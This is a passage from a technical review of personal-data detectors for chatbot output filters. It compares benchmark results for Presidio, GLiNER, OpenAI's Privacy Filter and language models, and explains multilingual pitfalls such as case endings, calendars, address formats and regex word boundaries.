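The two language models did almost as well on rare types as on common ones, while Presidio found almost no instances of many types. Part of this gap arises because the language models received instructions written for this test, while Presidio and Privacy Filter have no label for many of the 51 types. REDACT also counts the first name and surname inside each full name as separate details. A detector that marks the four main details in the example sentence but misses the two nested names has perfect precision and a recall of 4/6, which gives an F1 of 0.80.

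The methods differed even more on the most sensitive tier, which includes health, religion, ethnicity and birth dates. Presidio had a recall of 0.07 on this tier, compared with 0.42 for GLiNER, 0.57 for Privacy Filter, 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio's recall was higher, at 0.23, on the least sensitive tier, which includes towns and job titles. The other four methods did best on the most sensitive tier.

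Privacy Filter's 0.57 is puzzling, because the model has no label for health or religion. Vats and colleagues attribute much of it to the model's broad label for account numbers, but under their own rules account numbers are in the middle tier. Birth dates, which are in the top tier and have a matching label, may be a better explanation.

REDACT also records whether a text gives a detail in full ("John Smith"), in part ("J. Smith") or in masked form ("[NAME]"). Presidio's recall was 0.23 for full mentions, 0.02 for partial ones and 0.07 for masked ones. GPT-4.1 reached 0.78 on partial mentions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.84, but both did worse on masked ones. Partial mentions matter more than masked ones to an output filter, because leaving "A. Kowalska" visible can expose her, while ignoring "[NAME]" exposes nobody. However, the masked group also includes words with scanning errors, such as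 "rn" for "m", which a reader can often decipher.

The tiers themselves are open to dispute, since the two annotators who checked them agreed in 90.5% of cases but with a kappa of only 0.25. The formula shows how both can be true:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.87, so the annotators gave nearly every detail the same verdict and disagreed on about 48 of the 510. The low kappa therefore means that they rarely agreed on which tier labels were doubtful, not that most of the labels are wrong. Label noise of this kind could produce a difference of a few points between tiers, but hardly the gap between 0.07 and 0.77.

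Synthetic text is a bigger limitation. Vats and colleagues point out that generated texts often state religion or health in distinctive words, as in "Religion: Catholic". A real answer might only imply religion, for example by saying that Anna Kowalska sings at Mass every Sunday. Nobody has yet measured whether the ranking of detectors on REDACT holds for real text. Claude Opus 4.6 also helped to list the patterns, which may have favoured Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both language models with stronger ones, so the top scores are out of date.

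### Clues before, after and missing

Averages over many texts don't show why a detector misses a phone number in one sentence and finds it in another. OpenAI tested one likely cause by having language models write about 3,560 short English texts of three kinds. In some a clue came just before the personal detail ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"), in others it came just after, and the rest consisted of the detail alone. Privacy Filter's recall was as follows:

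| Type | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Person name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Private web address | 0.942 | 0.872 | 0.835 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Password or key | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |

Phone numbers and dates of birth are harder to recognize without the surrounding text than names and email addresses are. An email address contains an @ sign, and "Anna Kowalska" looks like a name anywhere, but "07700 900142" could be an order number and "03/04/1987" could be the date of an invoice.

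The problem is made worse by OpenAI's label policy, under which the model should mark a date only if the date identifies a private person. There is no evidence of this when a date stands alone, so leaving it unmarked is arguably correct. Precision for dates was 1.000 in all three groups, which is consistent with the model marking a date only when it has good evidence.

A clue works much better before the personal detail than after it, even though the model can use text in both positions in these short texts. This may be because the model started out as a text generator, which could use only earlier tokens, or because people usually write "Phone:" before a number, so the training texts probably did too. OpenAI does not explain the difference and did not test either possibility.

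The low recall for addresses is also unexplained, and it is unclear how OpenAI scored this test. Its report gives an overall recall of 0.863 for the texts with the clue first, but a separate breakdown by language gives 0.956 for the same number of English texts. The differences between the three groups are more reliable than the exact values.

Whether an output filter catches a phone number can depend on how the answer is worded. The words that identify the number come before it in "Anna can be reached on 07700 900142" and after it in "07700 900142 is her mobile", and they are missing when a chatbot replies with only the number. Adding words from the user's question, as Presidio allows, might help here too, but OpenAI reports no test of this.

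Other detectors also miss more personal data when the text does not name its type. Singh and Narayanan tested Presidio and two small trained models, Piiranha and StarPII, on about 17,000 generated passages. Some passages named the type of detail ("Order was delivered to Zip Code 209011") and others did not ("Order was delivered to 209011"). On the simplest passages, removing the type name raised the share in which the detector marked nothing from 3% to 12% for Presidio, from 22% to 39% for Piiranha and from 54% to 91% for StarPII. StarPII did worst partly because its developers built it for program code.

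Sometimes the text that identifies something as personal data appears earlier in the conversation. In another of OpenAI's tests, a user explains that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, and much later writes that "marigold" is 7281-0543-98217. Privacy Filter's recall fell as the distance between the two statements grew. OpenAI thinks the model's training data contained too few examples of this kind. The model also cannot use context more than about 1,000 tokens away. A general-purpose language model that receives the whole conversation is not limited to such a short span, but OpenAI did not include one for comparison.

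Misleading clues can also cause a detector to miss personal data. OpenAI wrote texts that call a date "a cheese-aging batch code" or a card number "a dice-roll sequence", and Privacy Filter's recall on these was 0.687. Anyone who wants to get a number past a filter could use the same trick. Recall was 0.674 for details whose digits were spelled out as words. For details broken across lines, it was 0.812, but more than half of the filter's marks were wrong.

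### Why one model scores 0.96 and 0.37

OpenAI reported an F1 of 0.960 for Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k in April 2026. A month later, Zaratiana and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.373 for the same model on a different dataset, SPY, so the two figures could both be correct.

The matching rule accounts for less than a third of the gap. OpenAI's figure counts tokens and the other counts exact spans, but OpenAI also measured SPY by token and got 0.545, which still leaves a gap of 0.415. Scoring SPY by exact spans lowers the result further, to 0.373 in the test by Zaratiana and colleagues and to about 0.46 in a larger one by Uppala.

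Label policy matters more. Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov (2025), in *SPY*, describe how they made the 8,688 texts in four steps:

1. The language model Llama 3 70B wrote a legal question or a medical consultation in the voice of an invented person.
2. It added placeholders for the writer's own details, such as a name, phone number or address.
3. Software replaced the placeholders with made-up values.
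4. Llama added details that do not belong to the writer, and the labels treat these as harmless.

Savkin and colleagues ran a model that marks every name. On the legal questions, its recall was 0.895 but its precision was only 0.215, so nearly four in five of its marks counted as errors.

Email addresses give the clearest evidence that differences in labelling policy also lower Privacy Filter's score. Uppala measured an F1 of 0.969 for email addresses on PII-Masking-300k, but 0.504 on SPY's medical texts and 0.459 on its legal ones. Email addresses are no harder to recognise in a legal question, so the score fell mainly because the datasets differ on whose addresses count as personal data.

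Fine-tuning on a tenth of SPY's training texts, which raised Privacy Filter's token-level F1 from 0.545 to 0.962, points the same way. Combining the precision and recall from before and after shows which change mattered more:

| Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.414 (before) | 0.795 (before) | 0.545 |
| 0.414 (before) | 0.960 (after) | 0.579 |
| 0.963 (after) | 0.795 (before) | 0.871 |
| 0.963 (after) | 0.960 (after) | 0.962 |

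Better precision alone would have closed most of the gap, which is consistent with a difference in policy. The gain in recall probably comes from SPY's unusual account numbers, which the model had to learn. But the training and test texts came from the same process, so the model may also have learned patterns in Llama's writing that help it tell the writer's details from other people's.

Similarity to the training text is the remaining cause, and the hardest to measure. OpenAI did not train on PII-Masking-300k, but it describes only SPY as slightly different from what the model learned on. Uppala ran several detectors on six English collections without further training. All six are synthetic, and the scores are for exact spans:

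| Test set | Presidio | GLiNER | Privacy Filter | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.855 | 0.543 |
| Nemotron-PII (many industries) | 0.438 | 0.538 | 0.559 | 0.478 |
| Kiji (customer support) | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.596 | 0.420 |
| Gretel (financial documents) | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.554 | 0.576 |
| SPY, medical | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.464 | 0.702 |
| SPY, legal | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.453 | 0.587 |

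Privacy Filter scores below 0.6 on every test set except PII-Masking-300k. SPY's author-only rule can't explain the drop on Nemotron-PII, Kiji or Gretel. The model also missed about half of the labelled details in the financial documents. The best detector varies by test set. Privacy Filter beats GPT-4o by 0.31 on PII-Masking-300k but trails it by 0.24 on SPY's medical texts. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of detectors on different kinds of text, also concludes that no single design is best everywhere.

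The labels in PII-Masking-300k also affect the score. OpenAI calculated even its uncorrected figure of 0.960 after using rules to remove labels from placeholders such as "Unknown" and resolve conflicting labels for the same string. The later review found missing labels in about 8,000 texts, roughly one in six. Nearly half of the filter's apparent false alarms were real personal data.

OpenAI also asked a language model whether the labelled details that Privacy Filter had missed were really personal data. Human reviewers agreed with that model only 85% of the time, so OpenAI did not change those labels. If some of them are wrong, the filter's true recall is higher than reported.

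Zaratiana and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from SPY than it supports. They write that its texts are "drawn from naturally occurring text", and take their model's score as evidence that training on synthetic data works on real documents. Savkin and colleagues, who created SPY, call it "entirely synthetic". They also say they could not assess how well their method transfers to real data, and advise using the dataset and their trained model only for research. The comparison between detectors is still valid, but it measures how well a model trained on one kind of synthetic text handles another.

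### Differences between types of data

Accuracy also varies widely between entity types, which a single F1 score does not show. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) combined ten public datasets covering 48 entity types and tested eight existing systems on 1,398 of the texts. Presidio did best, with an overall F1 of 0.139 under exact matching. It scored 0.307 for locations, 0.264 for people and 0.128 for email addresses, but zero for usernames, street addresses and payment cards.

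These scores reflect the merged labels at least as much as the detectors. The most common type, with 873 of the 3,383 labelled items, consists of accounting terms from company reports, such as revenue and assets, which are not personal data. Together with a "miscellaneous" type, they make up 31% of the items, so a detector that found all the other items but none of these would have a recall of only 0.69.

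The merging also created contradictory labels. Jha put gender, age, height and eye colour under "person", but kept "name" as a separate type for names from certain sources. Labelling "Anna Kowalska" as a person therefore counts as correct or as an error depending on the source of the text.

Some zero scores look like errors in the test itself. Jha lists IBANs as a type that Presidio doesn't cover, though Presidio has a built-in recogniser for them. Presidio's low score on email addresses is just as suspicious, since Savkin and colleagues measured its recall on them at about 0.92. PIIBench is therefore poor evidence that existing detectors hardly work. It does show how narrow a specialised model can be, since one trained on accounting terms had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.02.

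Singh and Narayanan's test covers 16 types of data, with formats from India, Britain, the United States and elsewhere. The table gives the share of passages in which each detector marked nothing at all:

| Type | Presidio | Piiranha | StarPII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.8% | 2.0% | 22.1% |
| Person name | 7.4% | 10.1% | 23.0% |
| Date of birth | 6.2% | 29.4% | 62.6% |
| Phone number | 2.8% | 33.7% | 77.5% |
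| Payment card | 18.1% | 34.3% | 64.0% |
| Passport number | 1.0% | 47.4% | 77.7% |
| Vehicle registration | 5.7% | 61.4% | 88.2% |

The two trained models detect email addresses and names more accurately than numbers whose format varies by country, a pattern similar to the one in OpenAI's clue test.

Presidio appears to do very well on Singh and Narayanan's test, although it came last on REDACT. Much of the difference comes from how the two score detectors. Singh and Narayanan counted a passage as a failure only if the detector marked nothing in it, and most passages contained other personal details besides the one under test, so a detector could miss that one and still pass. When Presidio found the right string, it gave it the wrong type 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the kind of passage, and REDACT counts a wrong type as an error. Labelling a passport number as a date does no harm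 if the filter masks everything it finds, but a filter set to mask passports and keep dates would let the number through.

Dates also cause false alarms. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.587 for Privacy Filter on 100 short texts that come with the model, with dates accounting for 44.5% of the false alarms. The sample is tiny and uses only seven templates, but the result suggests that making the filter more sensitive to dates would also make it mask more harmless ones.

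### Nursing notes and synthetic queries

Synthetic text can make a detector look better than it is. According to *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, the likely reasons are that generated text may lack the jargon, mistakes and ambiguity of real writing. The most direct evidence comes from *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026), which used the same scoring program on real nursing notes and synthetic search queries. Intensive care nurses wrote the notes, but the hospital's data providers had replaced the original names, dates and numbers with realistic substitutes. The program counted any overlap with a true span as a detection, whatever type the detector assigned.

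| Detector | Recall, nursing notes | Precision, nursing notes | Recall, synthetic queries | Precision, synthetic queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deid (rules and word lists) | 97.3% | 72.6% | 85.9% | 94.7% |
| Gemma 4 with patterns | 96.5% | 83.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Stanford/Penn (trained on medical text) | 96.1% | 63.6% | 99.7% | 97.7% |
| GLiNER | 76.8% | 11.1% | 99.2% | 70.7% |
| Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% | 70.2% | 96.7% |

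On the synthetic queries, GLiNER found almost everything, and its recall was within half a point of the two best detectors. On the nursing notes, it missed nearly a quarter of the personal details, and about nine in ten of the passages it marked were wrong. Privacy Filter missed two thirds of the details in the notes, probably partly because its label policy covers only dates that identify a private person, while American health privacy rules treat most dates in a patient's record as identifiers.

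The rule-based detector performed well, the reverse of the REDACT result. It had an advantage because its developers built it on these same notes and took some of its word lists from them. Without those lists, its recall was still 96.1%. Gemma 4, a general-purpose model running on Burkin's own computer, also had an advantage, because Burkin developed its prompt after studying errors on other notes from the same collection. Privacy Filter and GLiNER received no such tuning.

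Rules without local knowledge did much worse on the cancer notes from Houston. Palacios and colleagues found that patterns alone had 96.4% precision but 57.4% recall. Adding a general named-entity model raised recall to 77.3% but lowered precision to 34.4%, because the model tagged drugs, diagnoses and body parts as names.

Accuracy can also fall between two kinds of real text in the same language. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, trained one small model on 4,470 Dutch notes from a Belgian hospital and another on synthetic Dutch notes. They then measured the share of identifying characters that each model found:

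| Training text | Synthetic notes | Hospital notes | Family doctors' notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes | 96.6% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| Synthetic notes | 99.8% | 96.1% | 90.3% |

Hellemans and colleagues compared a model trained on real hospital notes with one trained on synthetic text. Each did best on the kind of text it was trained on, and both did worst on family doctors' notes, where the synthetic-text model beat the hospital model. The researchers suggest that the hospital model had learned the hospital's own writing habits along with the task. Changing how patients' names were written lowered its recall by as much as 19.2 points, while no change they tried lowered the other model's recall by more than 4.6 points.

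In the same study, Privacy Filter found 72.1% of the identifying characters in the hospital notes. On the family doctors' notes, it masked 11.5% of the harmless text, compared with 0.3% for the hospital-trained model.

Burkin advises hospitals to measure recall on a sample of their own notes, whichever detector they choose. This is harder for a chatbot operator. If 0.5% of answers contain personal data, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about five such answers, too few to estimate recall. The operator would have to label many thousands of answers or insert invented details into some of them, and inserting details would create another synthetic test.

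## How names, dates, addresses and numbers differ between languages

Most of the examples so far have been in English, where a capital letter suggests a name, spaces separate words and a house number comes before its street. A detector built for English usually depends on these habits. Here is the example sentence in Polish:

> Anna Kowalska urodziła się 3 kwietnia 1987 r., mieszka w Leeds i można do niej zadzwonić pod numer 07700 900142.

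All four details are still there, but a pattern for English month names misses "kwietnia", and so does a list of Polish months that gives only the dictionary form, "kwiecień". Polish is one of the easier cases because it uses the Latin alphabet, capital letters and spaces between words.

### Names without capitals or spaces

Arabic, Hindi and Chinese have no capital letters, so a detector cannot use them to tell a name from an ordinary word. Capital letters are little help in German, which capitalises every noun, so "Koch" can be a surname or the word for "cook".

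Names that are also ordinary words are harder to detect in scripts without capital letters. The Chinese characters 高明 can be the name Gao Ming or an adjective meaning "brilliant". In languages with capitals, the first word of a sentence can still be ambiguous because it is capitalized whether or not it is a name. The Turkish sentence "Deniz çok güzel" can mean either that a person called Deniz is very beautiful or that the sea is.

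Chinese, Japanese and Thai also put no spaces between words. A standard Chinese example is 南京市长江大桥, the name of a bridge:

| Division | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 南京市 / 长江大桥 | Nanjing City / Yangtze River Bridge |
| 南京 / 市长 / 江大桥 | Nanjing / mayor / Jiang Daqiao |

The second division mistakes part of the bridge's name for a mayor. Splitting text into words before running the detector can therefore create a false name or hide a real one.

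*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), a paper about language models, reports that splitting text at spaces does not suit Chinese, Japanese or Korean. This problem also applies to detectors. A label-conditioned extractor that split text this way would treat a whole Chinese clause as one word, so it could return only the whole clause. Korean is a less clear case because it does have spaces, but they separate units that can hold several meaningful parts. For example, 안나는 is "Anna" plus an ending that marks the topic, so a detector that marks the whole unit hides slightly more than the name.

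Human annotators may also struggle with text that has no spaces between words. In *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs*, Meena, Skubisz and colleagues (2025) had people label personal data in 13 locales. The annotators' recall for Chinese fell slightly between the pilot and full production, and the researchers suggest the lack of word boundaries as a reason. That explanation is doubtful because their measure compared only the type, number and order of the details, not where each began and ended. A misplaced boundary would count as an error only if it split one name into two or merged two into one.

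### Case endings

In Polish, a name changes its ending according to its role in the sentence:

| Case | Form | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Nominative | Anna Kowalska | Anna Kowalska lives in Leeds |
| Genitive | Anny Kowalskiej | the number of Anna Kowalska |
| Dative | Annie Kowalskiej | I gave it to Anna Kowalska |
| Accusative | Annę Kowalską | I know Anna Kowalska |
| Instrumental | Anną Kowalską | I live with Anna Kowalska |

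A search for "Anna Kowalska" finds only the first form. Searching for the shared beginning of the surname, "Kowalsk", finds all five, but also her brother, Piotr Kowalski. Russian surnames also vary by sex. W3C, which sets web standards, gives the example of Boris Yeltsin's wife, Naina Yeltsina.

Town names also change form in Polish. "In Kraków" is "w Krakowie" and "in Łódź" is "w Łodzi", so matching against a plain list of Polish towns misses both. Software can first reduce each word to its dictionary form, but this requires a dictionary or model for that language, which may not cover rare surnames.

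Endings can also cause errors after detection. A filter that replaces each person with a numbered marker may treat "Anna Kowalska" and "Anny Kowalskiej" as two people. An LLM detector may find "Annę Kowalską" but return the dictionary form, "Anna Kowalska", which the software then cannot find in the text.

Masking can reverse the meaning of a sentence. "Annę Kowalską pozwał Piotr Nowak" means that Piotr Nowak sued Anna Kowalska, and only the endings show who sued whom. Masking turns this into "[PERSON] pozwał [PERSON]", which a Polish reader would naturally take to mean that the first person sued the second. A marker that included the grammatical case would prevent this.

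### Name order

Some filters mask a surname and keep the first name, or use the surname to link "Ms Kowalska" to "Anna Kowalska". Both need to know which part is which, and position is a poor guide. W3C gives these examples:

| Name | Parts, in order | Usual short form |
|---|---|---|
| Björk Guðmundsdóttir (Iceland) | given name, "Guðmundur's daughter" | Björk |
| Isa bin Osman (Malaysia) | given name, "son of", father's name | Mr Isa |
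| María José Carreño Quiñones (Spanish-speaking countries) | double given name, father's family name, mother's family name | Señorita Carreño |
| Nguyễn Tấn Dũng (Vietnam) | family name, middle name, given name | Mr Dũng |
| 毛泽东, Mao Ze Dong (China) | family name, generational name, given name | Mr Mao |

A filter that masks the last word of a name as the surname would leave "Mao" visible, and one that searches for a title and the last word would look for "Señorita Quiñones", which is not how people address her. In Thailand people often go by a nickname unrelated to their real name. The former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra, for example, has the nickname Maew, which no rule about word order could link to his real name.

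Some people have only one name. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for encoding the world's scripts, considered single names in Indonesia when it planned a common way to format names. Many forms still require a surname, and W3C warns that people without one type "." or "Mr." instead. If a customer database contains such entries, a filter that searches a model's answers for every surname in it would match every full stop.

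Names can also reveal more than identity. A patronymic gives the father's name. W3C's examples include a South Indian name made up of a town, a given name and a caste, and an Arabic name that ends in "al-Filistini" ("the Palestinian"). Masking only the given name would leave a strong hint of ethnic origin, which is special category data.

Splitting names into their parts is hard even for the people who build the tests. Vats and colleagues required separate labels for the parts of every full name in their test set, and wrote rules for Hungarian, Spanish, Russian and East Asian names. The finished test set failed this requirement but passed their other five quality checks. Most of the problems came from patronymics, compound surnames and names whose order does not show which part is which. A low score for name parts in those languages may therefore reflect wrong labels as well as weak detectors.

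### Several spellings of one name

A name can be spelled in several ways when it is converted from one script to another. In Russian, Anna Kowalska is usually Анна Ковальская. Converting that back into Latin letters gives "Anna Kovalskaya", which an exact search for the original would miss. The surname of the Russian president Boris Yeltsin can be written Jelzin in German and Eltsine in French.

Japanese names are harder to match because the conversion to Latin letters is ambiguous in both directions. According to W3C, four different surnames, 庄司, 庄子, 東海林 and 小路, can all become "Shōji" in Latin letters, and 東海林 can also be read "Tōkairin". A filter that blocks one person's name would therefore need several spellings, and each Latin spelling would also block people with other surnames.

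Accents add smaller variations. One of Hsu and Berlin's lists of clue words includes the German for "driving licence" as both "führerschein" and "fuhrerschein". It omits "fuehrerschein", although Germans who cannot type ü normally write ue. Someone who knows German would probably have noticed the gap.

### Dates and calendars

In Britain 03/04/1987 means 3 April, and in the United States it means 4 March. A date in this format is ambiguous if the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, which is true of 132 dates a year (12 × 11), or 36%. A filter can mask the whole date without determining the order, but it needs the correct order to shorten the date to a month and year or compare it with a customer record. A pattern that requires the day first and allows no month above 12 will reject the American date 04/23/1987.

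Other countries count years differently. This is how Anna Kowalska's date of birth looks in several calendars:

| Calendar | 3 April 1987 | How the year relates to 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3 April 2530 | add 543 |
| Japanese | 3 April, Shōwa 62 | subtract 1925 |
| Taiwanese | 3 April 76 | subtract 1911 |
| Iranian | 14 Farvardin 1366 | subtract 621 |
| Ethiopian | 25 Megabit 1979 | subtract 8 |

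A common pattern for birth years is `(19|20)\d{2}`, which matches four digits starting with 19 or 20. The only year in the table it matches is the Ethiopian one, which would be mistaken for a Gregorian year. The Taiwanese date, written as 76/04/03, can also be mistaken for a date in 1976, which would make her eleven years too old. Software that skips future dates might miss the Thai version because its year is 2530.

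Converting a year to another calendar sometimes requires the full date. The Iranian year starts in March, so someone born on 3 March 1987 was born in 1365, not 1366. In Japan, 1989 is Shōwa 64 up to 7 January, when the emperor died, and Heisei 1 from the next day. Japanese documents often write the first year of an era as 元年, which contains no digit, so a pattern that requires a number for the year misses it.

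Vats and colleagues' test set includes birth dates in seven non-Gregorian calendars. A detector that only has to mask these dates can recognise them by their era and month names, without converting them to Gregorian dates.

### Addresses

A simple pattern for English addresses matches a number, a capitalised word and then "Street", "Road" or "Avenue", as in "24 Lincoln Avenue". Private AI's *Natural Language v. Regex*, a blog post from a company that sells a detector, gives a German address that this pattern would miss, "Eugen-Schoenhaar-strasse 21, 10423 Berlin", because the house number follows the street and the word for "street" is joined to the name.

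Chinese addresses start with the largest unit. An invented one is 北京市朝阳区人民路24号3栋201室, which gives the city of Beijing, then Chaoyang District, Renmin Road, number 24, building 3 and room 201. Stopping too early is therefore more dangerous in a Chinese address, where the detector hides the city and leaves the room number visible, than in an English one, where it hides the house and street and leaves the town. Partial matching scores the two errors the same. The Chinese order helps a filter on streamed text, because the city arrives first and gives the filter time to hold back the rest.

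Most Japanese addresses have no street name. "1-9-1 Marunouchi, Chiyoda-ku, Tokyo" means building 1 in block 9 of the first district of Marunouchi. Without the place names, "1-9-1" could be a date or a section number in a manual.

In parts of India and Central America, people describe a home's location by its surroundings, such as "the blue house 200 metres north of the church". This may lead a visitor to the door more reliably than a postcode, but every word is ordinary, so a detector can recognise the description only from the meaning of the sentence. The detector's label policy has to specify whether such descriptions count as addresses.

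Formats can differ between countries that share a language. Dutch is spoken in both the Netherlands and Belgium, but postcodes in the Netherlands have four digits and two letters, while Belgian postcodes have only four digits and can look like a year. Many developers therefore write separate rules for each locale. Rajgarhia and colleagues, for example, use separate locales for Dutch in the Netherlands and Belgium, Portuguese in Portugal and Brazil, and Chinese in China and Singapore.

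### Phone numbers and identity numbers

Patterns for finding phone numbers are often written for one country's way of grouping digits. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) uses a pattern for groups of three, three and four digits, as in North America, and then rejects area codes that start with 0 or 1. The pattern cannot match "07700 900142", which has groups of five and six. French numbers are written in five pairs, and Polish mobile numbers in three groups of three.

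Requiring phone numbers to have an international prefix such as +44 avoids the problem of differences in digit grouping. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* accepted only numbers with such a prefix, which reduced false matches across many languages. This rule suits a study that needs reliable examples, but an output filter using it would miss too many numbers, since people rarely write the prefix for others in the same country.

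A library of national formats works only for the countries the operator selects. A developer's comment on Presidio (2025) lists eight default regions for phone numbers, which do not include Japan or China. The list also uses "UK" for Britain instead of the standard code, GB, so British operators should test whether the defaults find numbers without +44.

National identity numbers vary even more. Some formats, such as internet addresses, are the same everywhere, but India's Aadhaar number and Belgium's social security number each need their own rule. Meena and colleagues found that annotators kept confusing social security, health and national identity numbers, partly because some countries use one in place of another.

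Many countries include check digits in their identity numbers, each using its own formula, and small differences can make a general pattern fail. The last character of an 18-character Chinese identity number can be an X, which stands for a check value of 10. Since there are eleven possible check values, a pattern that expects 18 digits misses about 1 number in 11.

Rules that validate check digits also go out of date. Microsoft's rule for South Korean resident registration numbers requires a valid checksum, and assigns higher confidence if a related word appears nearby in Korean, English or Korean written in Latin letters. But South Korea stopped putting a check digit in newly issued numbers in October 2020, so the rule will reject most numbers issued since then.

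National identity numbers often contain other personal data. In Poland, the identity number of a woman born on 3 April 1987 starts with 870403, and its tenth digit shows her sex. If an operator masks birth dates but not identity numbers, the output can still reveal a person's birth date.

### A pattern that misses a number

Patterns can also fail because of the characters around a number. The pattern `\b\d{11}\b` matches eleven digits with a word boundary at each end. Python's manual for pattern matching, *re — Regular expression operations*, defines a word boundary as the point between a word character and a non-word character, or between a word character and the start or end of the text. By default, word characters are the letters and digits of all scripts, plus the underscore.

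In "Call 07700900142", a space comes before the number, so there is a word boundary and the pattern matches. In the Chinese equivalent, 请拨打07700900142, the number comes right after 打. Python treats both 打 and 0 as word characters, so there is no boundary between them and the pattern misses the number.

Two changes solve this problem. Python has an ASCII setting, which limits word characters to unaccented English letters, the digits 0 to 9 and the underscore. The other option is to replace the pattern with `(?<!\d)\d{11}(?!\d)`, which requires only that there be no further digit on either side. The table shows what each version finds:

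| Text | `\b\d{11}\b`, default | `\b\d{11}\b`, ASCII setting | No digit on either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 07700900142 | found | found | found |
| 电话：07700900142 ("Phone:") | found | found | found |
| 请拨打07700900142 ("Please call") | missed | found | found |
| โทร ๐๗๗๐๐๙๐๐๑๔๒ ("Call", in Thai digits) | found | missed | found |
| REF07700900142 (an order reference) | not matched | not matched | false match |

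A quick test may miss the fault, as the second row shows. A colon is not a word character, so the default pattern finds phone numbers that follow one, as in a form, but misses them in sentences. The last version finds all four phone numbers but also falsely matches the order reference, which seems a good trade for an output filter.

The Thai row fails under the ASCII setting because `\d` then matches only 0 to 9. By default, `\d` matches decimal digits in any script, but a literal digit matches only itself. The earlier pattern for British mobiles begins with a literal 07, so it would miss the Thai version even with the default settings. The simplest remedy is to convert all digits to their ASCII equivalents before searching. Micro Focus' *Eduction Grammar Reference*, the manual for a commercial detector, describes something similar for East Asian text, where digits and Latin letters also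 come in a double-width form. The software recognises both widths and returns the ordinary one.

The same pattern can behave differently in another programming language. In JavaScript, which runs in web browsers, word characters and digits are always limited to ASCII, as in the third column, so a filter can catch a Chinese user's number in the browser and miss it on the server.

Programmers keep running into this problem. journey (2019), a user of the chatbot software Rasa, reported that its word-boundary patterns did not suit Chinese and suggested leaving the boundaries out for that language. In February 2026 a developer of the forum software Discourse (2026) found that its filter for banned words never matched a word inside a Chinese sentence. The proposed fix treats characters from nine groups, including Chinese, Thai and Khmer, as boundaries. Leaving boundaries out is riskier for numbers,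 because a pattern for eleven digits would then match the start of an 18-digit identity number.

Hindi vowel signs are separate characters that attach to a consonant, and Python does not count them as letters. The pattern `\w+`, which normally finds whole words, so splits अन्ना, the Hindi spelling of "Anna", into two fragments and drops the signs between and after them.

Unicode's more elaborate rules for word boundaries do not depend on Python-style word characters, according to Regular-Expressions.info. They place a boundary between a Chinese character and a digit but not between a Korean letter and a digit, so a search that relies on them can still miss a phone number written directly after Korean text.

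### Tokens that end inside a character

Token boundaries cause a related problem for trained models. In 王明天天迟到 ("Wang Ming is late every day"), the name is 王明, but its second character and the next one form 明天, the common word for "tomorrow". If the tokeniser keeps 明天 together, the filter can either mask only "Wang" or mask the name along with part of "every day".

In some scripts, a token can end inside a character. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes, an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese or Hindi character takes three. Many tokenisers build tokens from frequent byte sequences, so if a script was rare in the text used to build the tokeniser, a single character may be split into two or three tokens.

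Kim (2026), in *The Right Byte First*, tested the tokeniser of the open model Qwen3 on 17 languages written in Brahmic scripts, a family that includes the scripts of Thai and Hindi. Removing every token boundary that fell inside a written character, counting attached vowel signs as part of the character, reduced the number of tokens by 63%. The same step did not change the number of tokens in English. Kim chose mostly languages in which such splits are especially common, so the figure does not describe all non-Latin scripts.

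When a span ends inside a written character, the filter should always extend it to include the whole character. This hides a little too much, but shortening the span can leave the last letter of a name visible. If the filter splits the character instead, it may leave a vowel sign without its letter.

Splitting text into more tokens also reduces the context a model can use. In Kim's test, English needed 0.21 tokens per character and the 17 languages about 1.28, if vowel signs count as separate characters. Each layer of OpenAI's Privacy Filter can use 128 tokens on either side, which at those rates would cover about 610 characters of English but only 100 in the other languages. The filter's tokeniser is different, so the exact figures would differ, but a clue close enough for it to use in English may be too far away in Khmer.

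Software can detect personal data correctly but mask the wrong characters if it confuses bytes with characters. In UTF-8, "Anna Kowalska" has 13 characters and takes 13 bytes. "Annę Kowalską" is the same length but takes 15 bytes, because ę and ą take two each. If the detector reports positions in bytes and the filter reads them as characters, every mask after "Annę Kowalską" starts two characters too late, and the first two digits of a phone number stay visible. Tests on English text with only ASCII characters cannot reveal this error, because the byte and character counts are the same.

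### Text in more than one language

Zaratiana and colleagues point out that real documents often include signatures, quoted replies and fragments in other languages. In their test set, Vats and colleagues distinguish light language mixing, meaning borrowed words, from heavy mixing, where whole phrases or sentences alternate between languages.

Chatbot answers are especially likely to mix languages, because a chatbot generally answers in the user's language even when the details come from a text in another. If a user in Warsaw pastes in an English tenancy agreement and asks for a summary in Polish, the model translates the sentences but has to leave the British address and phone number as they are, or they would be useless. The Polish sentence about Anna Kowalska at the start of this section is an example.

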